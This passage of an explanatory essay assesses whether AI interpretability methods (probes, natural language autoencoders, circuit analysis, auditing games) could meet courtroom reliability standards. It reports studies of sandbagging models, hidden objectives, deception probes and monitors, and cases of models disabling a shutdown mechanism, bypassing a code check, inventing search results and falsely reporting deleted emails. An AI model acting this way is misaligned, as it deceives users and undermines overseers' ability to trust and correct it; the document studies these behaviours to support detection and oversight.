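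The AI equivalent of the salmon is a null model, which researchers know lacks the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used BERT, an early language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for signs that its activations distinguished positive reviews from negative ones. Some activation patterns correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance threshold, and a simple probe also predicted sentiment with some success.

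A standard correction for the number of tests would remove the correlations, as it would have for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network turns different words into different numbers, so a probe can learn about sentiment from a network that has learned nothing about it, for example by associating the numbers for "awful" with bad reviews.

The remedy is to run the whole analysis on the real model and then on many null models. If the method scores *T* on the real model, and there are *B* null models, then

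p = (1 + number of null models scoring *T* or higher) / (B + 1).

A small *p* means that a score as high as the real model's would be unlikely if the real model were no different from the null models. Suppose the expert's probe classifies 91% of transcripts correctly, and probes on 3 of 100 randomised copies do at least as well. Then *p* is 4/101, or about 4%. If none of the copies did as well, *p* would be about 1%, and with only twenty copies it would still be below 5%.

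The researchers then applied this test to a trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences and 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers passed the test.

Some findings survive comparison with randomised layers. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The numbers that the model assigns to words before its first layer accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers increased it slightly. By the end of the model, the difference between the trained and randomised layers was clear.

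A probe can fail the test because the information was already in the text and the model added little to it, so failure does not show that the information is missing. In the database case, the word "test" in the folder's path would be detectable even in a randomised copy of the agent, so the probe may be detecting that word rather than anything the agent worked out about the data. The expert could check this with transcripts where the folder's name is misleading, such as one where a folder called "test" is full of that morning's customer orders.

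Beating a random network is a weak test of an interpretability method. Researchers can make more demanding null models by shuffling the labels, randomising only some of the layers, or using a partly trained version of the model. Each rules out a different mistake, so the expert should say which she used and why. Several need only a single run of the model, so computing time is not a good reason to leave them out.

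### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four kinds of failure that researchers often lump together:

- Estimation error: the finding changes with the data or the random starting point, or appears only because the researcher ran many tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind she allowed fits the model badly. If she considers only circuits with ten components, she will find a best one, even if the model needs a thousand.
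- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: she measures one thing and asserts another, for example by treating a successful probe as proof that the model computes the concept.

Ordinary statistical care deals with estimation error, and comparisons with null models reveal many mismatches between what is measured and what is claimed. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 also targets those mismatches. An expert can expose misspecification by reporting how badly her best explanation fits. Non-identifiability is the hardest problem to fix because more data of the same kind will not help.

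### Why several explanations can fit one behaviour

A very small system can show the problem. Its input is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. The output therefore always equals the input.

A researcher looking for the circuit behind this behaviour would typically set everything outside a candidate circuit to 0 and check whether the output stays correct. It does if she keeps only A, only B, or both. If she prefers the smallest circuit, she is left with two candidates, A alone and B alone. She can't use simplicity to choose between them because A and B are interchangeable, and both answers are wrong about how the system works.

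She can solve the problem with a different experiment, setting A to 1 while the input is 0. The real system outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0, so she can reject it. Setting B to 1 instead eliminates the circuit that contains only A, which leaves the circuit with both components. She knew which experiment to run in this example, but finding the right one is an unsolved problem in a large model, where backup routes may operate on only some inputs. Exhaustive searches of small networks, even random ones, have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

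Probes have a similar problem for a different reason. Several classifiers can fit the same training transcripts perfectly and may disagree only on the transcript that matters. One might track whether the data are live, another the word "test", and a third the length of the folder's path. Restricting the probe to simple classifiers reduces the number of candidates. When the problem is that a model has several working routes, researchers need more varied interventions instead.

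Some researchers reply that a network runs one particular algorithm and that better methods will find it. They may be right, but they would still need evidence that rules out the alternatives. An expert who found three explanations that fit equally well should tell the court about all three. If she presents only her favourite, the court has only her word for the choice, which the Supreme Court objected to in *Joiner*.

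### How NLAs work, and what their score measures

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) come with a built-in score, which can make them look as if someone has already tested them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes NLAs built at Anthropic, each from two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from that description. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt activation matches the original more closely.

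The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from the original activation to its reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the original activation to the mean activation).

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean activation every time. The Anthropic NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on short summaries by Claude, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The reconstruction score does not require descriptions to be readable or true, so the researchers also penalized drifting from the style of those summaries, which kept the later descriptions readable.

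In August 2026, researchers tested how much this matters on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one NLA in the usual way and a second from initial summaries that Claude had been told to make false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70 and the second had 0.68. But when another Claude model checked the descriptions against the texts, it judged 99.3% of the second NLA's statements implausible, meaning untrue of the text.

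The normal NLA also performed poorly. Only 7.6% of its statements were plausible, down from 21% before reconstruction training.

Part of the explanation is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to write falsehoods. Earlier work had found that reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about the last word. When the researchers trained an NLA only on passages about the last word, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also be false in regular ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode.

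Training did remove some bad text in another version of the experiment, where every initial summary ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. That sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, because text that is the same for every activation cannot help reconstruct any particular one. But false text can survive training if it helps with reconstruction.

Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and larger models may do better. In the NLA that Anthropic trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 24% of statements about details were. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B.

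### Informative and mostly false

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. In all four, more than 75% of the claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. They also trained NLAs on three models and found that an index combining unsupported claims and bad writing rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims, so the two groups disagree about whether training makes the problem worse, though neither found that training reduces it.

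The descriptions were still informative. A language model given only a description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates more than 96% of the time.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether an autoencoder's reconstructor could identify the description that best fitted an activation. It preferred the true description to descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival description differed only in a single false claim, it preferred the true one just 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is not reliably better than the 50% expected from guessing. This matters in court because a lawsuit may well depend on a single claim, such as whether a database was live. The experiment covered only one autoencoder and only claims that could be checked against the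 conversation.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, whether or not they explain it correctly. Suppose a description reads "text about a customer database; the model has decided to ignore the warning". If the words about the database are enough to rebuild the activation, the words about the decision can be false without lowering the score. Šekrst and Geld want researchers to report these two kinds of statement separately. That would help a court, because lawyers will want to quote the statement about the decision.

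There is only weak evidence that true descriptions give better reconstruction than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that, on average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The results were noisy, so the method is little help in judging whether any one claim is true. They tested only claims about the text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

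### The developers' answer

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026), a plain-language account of the method, acknowledges that descriptions can be wrong and does not present the score as proof. It also says that false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text. The developers look for themes across many descriptions and try to confirm a finding with independent methods before fully trusting it. They also give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring points in the text, because those are more often true.

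In one of their cases, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributed to an output. The graphs also showed the model computing an answer ending in 91 in advance and relying on it more than on the tool's result.

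This is good practice, but Šekrst and Geld point out that it is hardest to follow in the most important cases. If a description suggests that a commercial model has a hidden motive, there may be no independent record to check it against. Anthropic's researchers did check descriptions suggesting that a model suspected it was being tested. Such descriptions became less common when the researchers made the test more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards that suspicion. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it could be a representation of how artificial the prompt looks, which would change in the same way.

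An investigator can therefore use an NLA to decide what to test next, but she should not treat its descriptions as findings unless another experiment supports them.

NLAs are improving in some respects. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training phase that rewards claims a language model can verify and penalises those it can refute. The proportion of true claims about the text rose substantially. When they had earlier applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

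The researchers also tested whether an NLA can reveal why a model made a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 31 multiple-choice questions. In the first 30, a black square marked the right option, and in the last it marked a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. Another language model then read the NLA description and judged whether the square had influenced the answer. The accuracy of these judgments stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of the researchers' changes to the NLA helped. The researchers suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

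*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a broader test, in which a predictor estimates whether an edit would change a model's behaviour, using either the transcript alone or the transcript plus an interpretability tool. Bazzani and Mossing report that on this kind of test, several such tools, including NLAs, did not improve predictions over the transcript alone. Anyone with access to the model can make the edit and observe the result instead of predicting it.

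### Why interventions are stronger, and how they mislead

An intervention can produce evidence against the explanation it tests. Šekrst and Geld give an example from research on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature for Texas that became active before the answer. When they suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the original answer, the swap would probably not have changed it.

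Interventions can also test NLA descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyme that it normally ended with "rabbit". They edited the NLA description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. This worked about half the time. But an edit containing the word "mouse" might simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

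The researchers ran a second experiment that avoided this problem. They asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Odd answers became more common, more so than when they steered in a random direction. This is good evidence that the representation affects the choice, but it does not show whether the representation is a belief about rewards or merely a copy of the instructions.

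Hu and colleagues also distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does. To show what it does, a researcher has to predict more than one effect, including where the change should appear and what should stay the same.

Backup routes can make a real cause look irrelevant. In the two-component system, switching off either A or B alone changes nothing, but switching off both changes the output. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. In large models, too, later components sometimes compensate when an earlier one is removed. Researchers call this the hydra effect. According to Hu and colleagues, the amount of compensation varies across inputs.

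Neuroscientists found a similar arrangement in mice, where both halves of the brain hold the plan for a coming movement. Activity soon recovered when they briefly silenced one half, but not in time for the movement when they silenced both.

Interventions can also make a component look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden loss disrupts other circuits that can work without the region. In language models, changing part of an activation can trigger a pathway that the model does not normally use, which can make a false explanation look right.

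These problems apply to resampling too. Suppose the folder was called "test" and also contained a note describing its contents as sample data. The expert renames the folder, the agent still deletes the database, and she concludes that the name was irrelevant. But either the name or the note might have been enough on its own to prompt the deletion. She needs to run the agent with both, with each alone, and with neither.

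### Controls to look for

Someone reading an expert's report on a model's internals can check whether:

- she wrote down her claim, and the result that would count against it, before the deciding experiment;
- she ran the same analysis on null models and reported how often they scored as well as the real one;
- her test transcripts include cases where an obvious cue, such as a folder name, is misleading;
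- the finding held up with different data and different random starting points;
- she reported every explanation that fitted about as well as her own;
- her interventions included a random change for comparison, and changes to several possible causes at once;
- she marked which statements in any NLA description she had confirmed by another method.

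## Measuring the error rate

An expert can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, and a court will want to know how often that happens. PCAST proposed using black-box studies to measure this for subjective methods. Nobody appears to have run a full black-box study on an interpretability method, though several groups have run parts of one.

### How to build the study

To test the database expert's method, researchers would need many agents that had deleted a database for a reason the researchers already knew. The practical way to get them is to plant the reason through training. For example, the researchers might train an ordinary model to treat everything in a folder called "test" as disposable, then give it a task in which it deletes live data. They would have to confirm that the training worked, because they would score the method's results against the planted reason.

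In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) show one way to confirm that a model is "sandbagging", meaning that it does worse on a test than it could. They trained models to underperform unless the input contained a password, and required each one to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task with the password than without it. A model that had lost the ability would not have improved with the password.

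The study also needs clean models, which lack the planted reason. A clean model works normally, unlike a null model with random weights, so an analyst could plausibly suspect it. It should start from the same base model as the planted ones and get about as much extra training. Otherwise the analysts could score well just by noticing which models had been retrained. Some clean models should also have harmless oddities, since real models have many.

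For an incident, the most useful clean model is one that did the same damage for a different reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum essay on investigating why models take harmful actions, proposes pairs of models that take the same bad action, one knowingly against the user's wishes and the other by mistake. A good analyst would incriminate only the model that knew. The researchers tried a rough version in which an agent had to pay back a friend called Thompson. The first agent had hidden instructions to send the money to a lookalike address, spelled "thompsom". The second paid the friend normally, and the researchers then changed every "thompson" in its transcript to "thompsom", so that both transcripts showed a payment to the same address although only the first agent was diverting money.

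In the database study, some agents might delete live data because of the folder name and others because they were ordered to free disk space. Analysts would get one model and one transcript at a time, without knowing how many of the models were clean. Taylor and colleagues had a referee enforce the rules. They also gave analysts a weaker model known to be clean, but banned them from comparing the suspect models with each other because someone investigating a real model would usually have only one.

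Free-form reports are hard to mark, because a vague one can seem to fit whatever the answer key says. Each analyst should therefore fill in the same form, which might ask for:

- the cause of the deletion, chosen from a list that includes "none of these" and "inconclusive";
- the point in the transcript where that cause took effect;
- a change to the model or the transcript that would have prevented the deletion;
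- the probability that her answer is right.

Testers should decide what counts as correct before anyone sees a model. Analysts in the game that Taylor and colleagues ran could win only by putting at least 90% confidence on every sandbagging model and at most 50% on every clean one, with evidence that the referee found clear enough. That rule probably led the analysts to exaggerate their confidence, as the researchers acknowledge. Penalising the squared difference between each stated probability and the truth would be better, because analysts would then do best by reporting what they believe.

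### What clean models add

An analyst who blames the folder name every time gets a perfect score if the folder name is the planted reason in every model. To show that her method is worthless, the study needs to include agents that deleted the database for other reasons, because only in those cases can she raise a false alarm.

Suppose the testers want to show that a method's false positive rate is below 5%. By the formula for studies without errors, the analysts have to examine 59 clean models without a false alarm, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05 and 0.95⁵⁸ is just over it. If they raise one false alarm, they need 93 clean models in total. The models also have to differ from each other, because an analyst might raise false alarms on all 59 near-copies of one model or on none of them, so the copies would count for little more than one model.

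The false positive rate matters so much because most suspicions may be unfounded. Suppose that in 10% of incidents like this one, the agent represented the database as live when it deleted it, and that the expert's method detects 80% of those cases. Out of 1,000 incidents, the method detects 80 of the 100 such cases. With a false positive rate of 5%, it also raises 45 false alarms among the other 900, so 80 of its 125 positive findings are right, or 64%. If the false positive rate is 20%, there are 180 false alarms, and the share of positive findings that are right falls to 80 out of 260, or 31%.

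In general,

P(true | positive) = (prior × sensitivity) / (prior × sensitivity + (1 − prior) × false positive rate).

With these numbers, the false positive rate has to be below about 9% before a positive finding is more likely right than wrong.

Nobody knows the right prior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have innocent explanations. In one, models solving mathematics problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results because it thought the real ones, which contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic, were an attempt to manipulate it. These cases are a good reason for initial scepticism, but they were chosen to make that point, so they don't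 show how often suspicion is justified. An expert could give the court the calculation for several priors. For example, if other evidence had already made the claim 50% likely, a positive finding from the method with the 20% rate would be right 80% of the time.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. In the best-known game, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in the reward model, the automatic grader that scores its answers during training, and to hide this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. No team seems to have received a clean model, one with no planted behaviour, since Taylor and colleagues present their own clean models as a departure from that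 game.

The 2025 game therefore gives no false positive rate. It also provides little evidence about sensitivity, because three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate as low as 25%, and all four teams were looking for the same objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data, so the results are weak evidence of what the teams could have learned from activations alone.

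Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same task to test NLAs. They replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen partly because it did not know about the earlier game. Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand, and the group tuned the marking rules until the results matched. They then froze the rules for all the runs, which is close to the pre-set scoring that a court would want.

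But the researchers had also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant feature. Explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer included individual quirks of the model but not the motive behind them. Someone investigating a new incident would not know which layer to choose.

The benchmark had one planted model and no clean ones, so nobody knows how often these auditors would report a hidden motive in an ordinary model. The nearest figure comes from a different experiment, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLA descriptions to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The descriptions indicated suspicion in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and both were conversations about designing tests. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise floor. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

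AuditBench covers many more behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses at the end was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best extra tool, which gave the model many varied pieces of text to continue and did not use activations. Tools that read or changed activations improved the results with some kinds of model and worsened them with others.

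Ten guesses are reasonable when the aim is to find leads, but an expert witness can't offer a court ten explanations and claim success if one is right. Every AuditBench model had something to find, so the benchmark does not measure false positives. There are signs that they would be a problem. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

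Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence that its user fails to use. One model had been made to cheat on programming tests, and a tool returned features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The error rate therefore depends on both the tool and its user, so a court should ask how often analysts like the testifying expert make errors with the tool.

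### A game with clean models

The game run by Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners is the closest to a proper black-box study. Analysts received two sandbagging models and three clean ones, some of which had harmless quirks meant to attract suspicion. They had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and later another 80 in which they could train them.

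In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three clean models was sandbagging, and they missed one of the two sandbagging models, which they judged the only model fit to deploy. One of the clean models was a copy of the model they had been using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. In the second phase, they classified two of the five correctly and still flagged two of the three clean models.

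An easier trial game with five other models had gone much better, with no false alarms on its three clean models. The researchers attributed the difference to the quirks, which those clean models lacked. They may well be right, but an analyst who flipped a coin to decide whether to flag each of three clean models would raise no false alarms in one game out of eight, and three false alarms just as often. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of analysts are too few to estimate an error rate.

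These figures also do not measure how reliable interpretability methods are, because the analysts relied mostly on transcripts and on trying different prompts. Their deception probes gave clearly raised scores on the sandbagging model that the analysts missed, but the probes also raised false alarms, and the analysts did not trust them enough to rely on them. One false alarm arose because the analysts had compared a clean model's scores with too small a set of ordinary conversations. It disappeared when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

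### Deception probes at a fixed false positive rate

A probe produces a score, so researchers can choose the threshold that gives the false positive rate they want and report the share of true cases the probe detects at that threshold. These two rates are more useful to a court than the usual summary, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

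In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect statements that the model believes to be false. In their most relevant test, two models gave the same denial of the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts contained nothing to distinguish the lie from the honest denial. One of the probes caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. An incident study needs this paired design, and the result is good evidence that activations can contain information that the transcript lacks.

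The result is less secure than those two numbers suggest. Another monitor had checked the model's written reasoning for lies, and the researchers kept only the lies it had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged. This removed many of the doubtful cases. Cooney and colleagues had earlier tried probes in a similar setting and found them ineffective. Across eight models with hidden goals, a much simpler method worked about as well as the probe. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to admitting and to denying that it had lied.

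The probe barely beat guessing on one of the eight models, with an AUROC of 0.63. After investigating, Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that, despite its training, this model did not necessarily believe it had the hidden goal in that context, so its denials may have been honest. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the context, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Their explanation may be right, but an error rate means little if testers can revise the correct answers after seeing the method's mistakes. A study meant for court would therefore have to establish what each model believes before anyone runs the probe.

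The same researchers also tested their probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task, and reported how many harmful steps the probes caught at a 1% false positive rate. They set the threshold using the harmless steps in the test data itself, so that rate was 1% by construction and could be higher on new cases.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, tested probes on deception that nobody had planted. They gave agents everyday tasks under some pressure, such as a broken file or a limit on queries, and always left an honest option. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its queries, deleted no emails, and told the user that it had deleted them all. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting false claims like this, but its results at fixed false positive rates look less impressive.

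| False alarms per ordinary turn | Deceptive transcripts caught | Honest 16-turn transcripts with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) | 15% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 56% |

The last column is an estimate rather than an experimental result. It is calculated from the average transcript length of 16 turns, as if false alarms on different turns were independent. They probably are not, so the real figures may be lower. The estimate is needed because Zhang and colleagues counted false alarms per turn but detections per transcript, which makes the probe look better than it would to someone judging whole incidents.

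The researchers replayed Gemini's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. An expert could use such a probe to argue that a transcript looks deceptive, but not to say what Gemini represented internally when it wrote its report.

### Planted and natural failures

Researchers plant behaviours so that they know the correct answer, but a planted behaviour may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow retraining changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, while a fault that emerged throughout training might be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform directly, so the models never had to plan it in their written reasoning, where a monitor might have detected it. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the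 researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Nobody knows which of these models most resembles a commercial agent that goes wrong by accident.

Natural failures usually have no known correct explanation against which to check a finding. In a case described in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, researchers asked the model Kimi K2 Thinking to add an automatic check to some code and then commit a file. The check blocked the commit because the code already contained errors. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, often after remarking on how much work they would be. The researchers predicted that if the model was avoiding effort, it would do this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They concluded that the laziness was real and that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment, but added that they could easily be wrong.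 Because nobody can check their conclusion against a known answer, the case cannot contribute to an error rate.

For some natural failures, the correct answers are partly known. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models developed in China, which often repeat official falsehoods when asked about politically sensitive subjects. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. Here, too, the researchers used only answers that another model had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly true. A sensible programme would measure the error rate on planted cases, then use partly known cases like these to check that the method still works on natural failures.

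### When a measured rate does not carry over

AI watermarks show how much an error rate can depend on the setting. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's text so that a detector can recognise it. Detectors are much easier to test than explanations of a model's behaviour, because researchers can produce as many marked and unmarked texts as they like. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) tested three detectors and scored them on the *Daubert* factors.

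| Watermark | False alarms on unmarked text | Marked texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0 of 237 | 21 of 30 |
| Unigram | 0 of 237 | 25 of 30 |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 10 of 184 | 24 of 30 |

After a language model reworded the marked texts, the detectors missed every KGW and Unigram watermark they had previously found, and 58 of 59 SynthID-Text watermarks. Tamim and Khan passed all three methods on testing and peer review, failed them on error rate and standards, and gave them partial credit for acceptance.

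Tamim and Khan cite an earlier evaluation in which the SynthID-Text detector recognised 99.8% of unaltered watermarked texts. In their own test, which used a different setup and texts of only 50 tokens (word fragments), it recognised 20%. An expert who quoted the 99.8% in a dispute over a short message would badly mislead the court. In the earlier evaluation, the KGW detector still recognised 86% of texts from one language model after one kind of alteration, but only 33% of texts from another model after the same alteration.

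Even the 20% depends on whether "uncertain" verdicts count as misses. All 24 SynthID-Text misses were verdicts of this kind. If we exclude them, as PCAST excluded inconclusive answers, the detector made no mistakes on marked text.

It may be too harsh to fail all three methods on error rate. The KGW detector missed most marked texts, so a negative result is weak evidence that a text is unmarked, but it produced no false positives in 237 tries. On texts like those in the test, a positive result would be more than 20 times as likely if the text were marked as if it were not. Tamim and Khan are right, however, in their main objection that the rates change too much between settings for an expert to apply them to a particular case.

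The need for test cases that resemble the incident is even stronger for probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues read their probes' scores after asking the agent a follow-up question about what it had done. The researchers had to make that question more specific in one of their two test environments, where the agents worked for longer, to avoid false alarms. The database expert would need to show that her test cases resembled the incident in model version, task length and the tools the agent was using.

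### "Known or potential"

A lawyer offering interpretability evidence would reply that the error-rate factor in *Daubert* covers a "known or potential" rate, and that no single factor is required. Courts have admitted experts who could not give a precise rate, including the Fourth Circuit in *Crisp*, on fingerprints, and the First Circuit in *Milward*, on benzene. On this view, a judge should not exclude the database expert just because nobody has tested her method on 59 clean models.

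This argument is probably right about admission, especially if she has tested her explanation by intervening on the model involved in the incident. But *Crisp* is one of the decisions that made the forensic reviews necessary, and Rule 702 now limits an expert to opinions that her method can support. Without a false positive rate, she can tell the jury what she measured and what happened when she changed the model, but she has no basis for saying how likely her explanation is to be right. She also can't easily argue that measuring the rate is impractical, since one research group built 56 models with planted behaviors for AuditBench, and clean models should be no harder to make.

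## Agreement between analysts, standards, peer review and acceptance

To measure an error rate, testers need models whose real reasons for acting they already know. An easier check, which doesn't need such models, is to have two competent analysts study the same agent and transcript separately and compare their reports. If such pairs often contradict each other, a court can tell that at least one analyst is often wrong, even if it can't tell which. PCAST called agreement between analysts reproducibility and required it of every forensic method. Agreement proves less than disagreement does, since two analysts can make the same mistake.

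### One model, 15,840 analyses

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file a description of the system's general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) studied circuits to test whether two analysts who used the same tool with different but defensible settings would file the same description.

The model was GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and the behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Circuit-finding software estimates how much each connection between the model's components matters to the answer and keeps the important ones. Before running it, an analyst has to make seven choices:

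- the formula for scoring each connection (six options);
- what to put in place of the signal on a connection she switches off (seven);
- which altered sentences supply the replacement signals (four, though two of the seven replacement methods don't use them);
- how to measure whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour (four);
- how good that measurement must be before she accepts the circuit (three);
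- the wording of the test sentences (two);
- the random seed, which here decides the sample of sentences (five).

Mahale took every option from a published implementation and fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring formulas crashed on the software library's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations of options. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A short program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour mainly arises (early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part (few, a moderate number or many).

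Two of these statements picked at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers and spread it over many components. The second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers and in few components. Opposing experts could therefore give a jury contradictory accounts of the same behaviour in the same model, and each could cite a published precedent for every setting used.

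### The flip rate and the filing rule

Mahale calls the 73.2% a flip rate. If *N* analyses produce statements, and *n* of them produce a particular statement, then

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1),

where the sum runs over the different statements. The fraction is the share of pairs that match, so *F* is the share that don't.

Suppose ten analysts examine the agent that deleted the database. Seven blame the folder name, two blame the order to free disk space, and one blames a misread warning. Counting each pair of analysts in both orders, there are 10 × 9 = 90 pairs, of which 7 × 6 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 44 agree. The other 46 conflict, so *F* is 46/90, or 51%, even though seven of the ten analysts gave the same answer.

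Mahale also proposes a rule for deciding when a claim is stable enough to file with a regulator. The analyst lists the settings that a competent colleague could defend, with a citation for each, runs them all, and finds the share that gives the most common statement. The claim passes if that share is at least 1 − α, where α is the tolerance. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of at least 95%, 90% and 80%. The share for the GPT-2 small circuits is 41.1%, which is too low for any of these tolerances.

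The rule would suit a court quite well, because a judge could apply it without deciding whose settings were right. But it isn't strict: if eight of the ten analysts blamed the folder name and two blamed the disk-space order, the claim would pass at the 20% tolerance, although 36% of the pairs of analysts would disagree. An expert could also make her claim look stable by listing few settings, so the other side should be free to add some.

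### Why the headline figure overstates the problem

Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of a possible 32,491 connections. The statement depends directly on size, which also affects which layers dominate. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27%. By contrast, fixing the measure of success, the most influential of the seven settings, still left a flip rate of 59.4%.

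The circuits also contain real information about the model. Mahale ran random circuits of the same sizes through the same program, and their flip rate was 42%, clearly worse than the 27% for the original circuits. The results for individual sizes are more complicated.

| Connections in the circuit | Analyses giving this size | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
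| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
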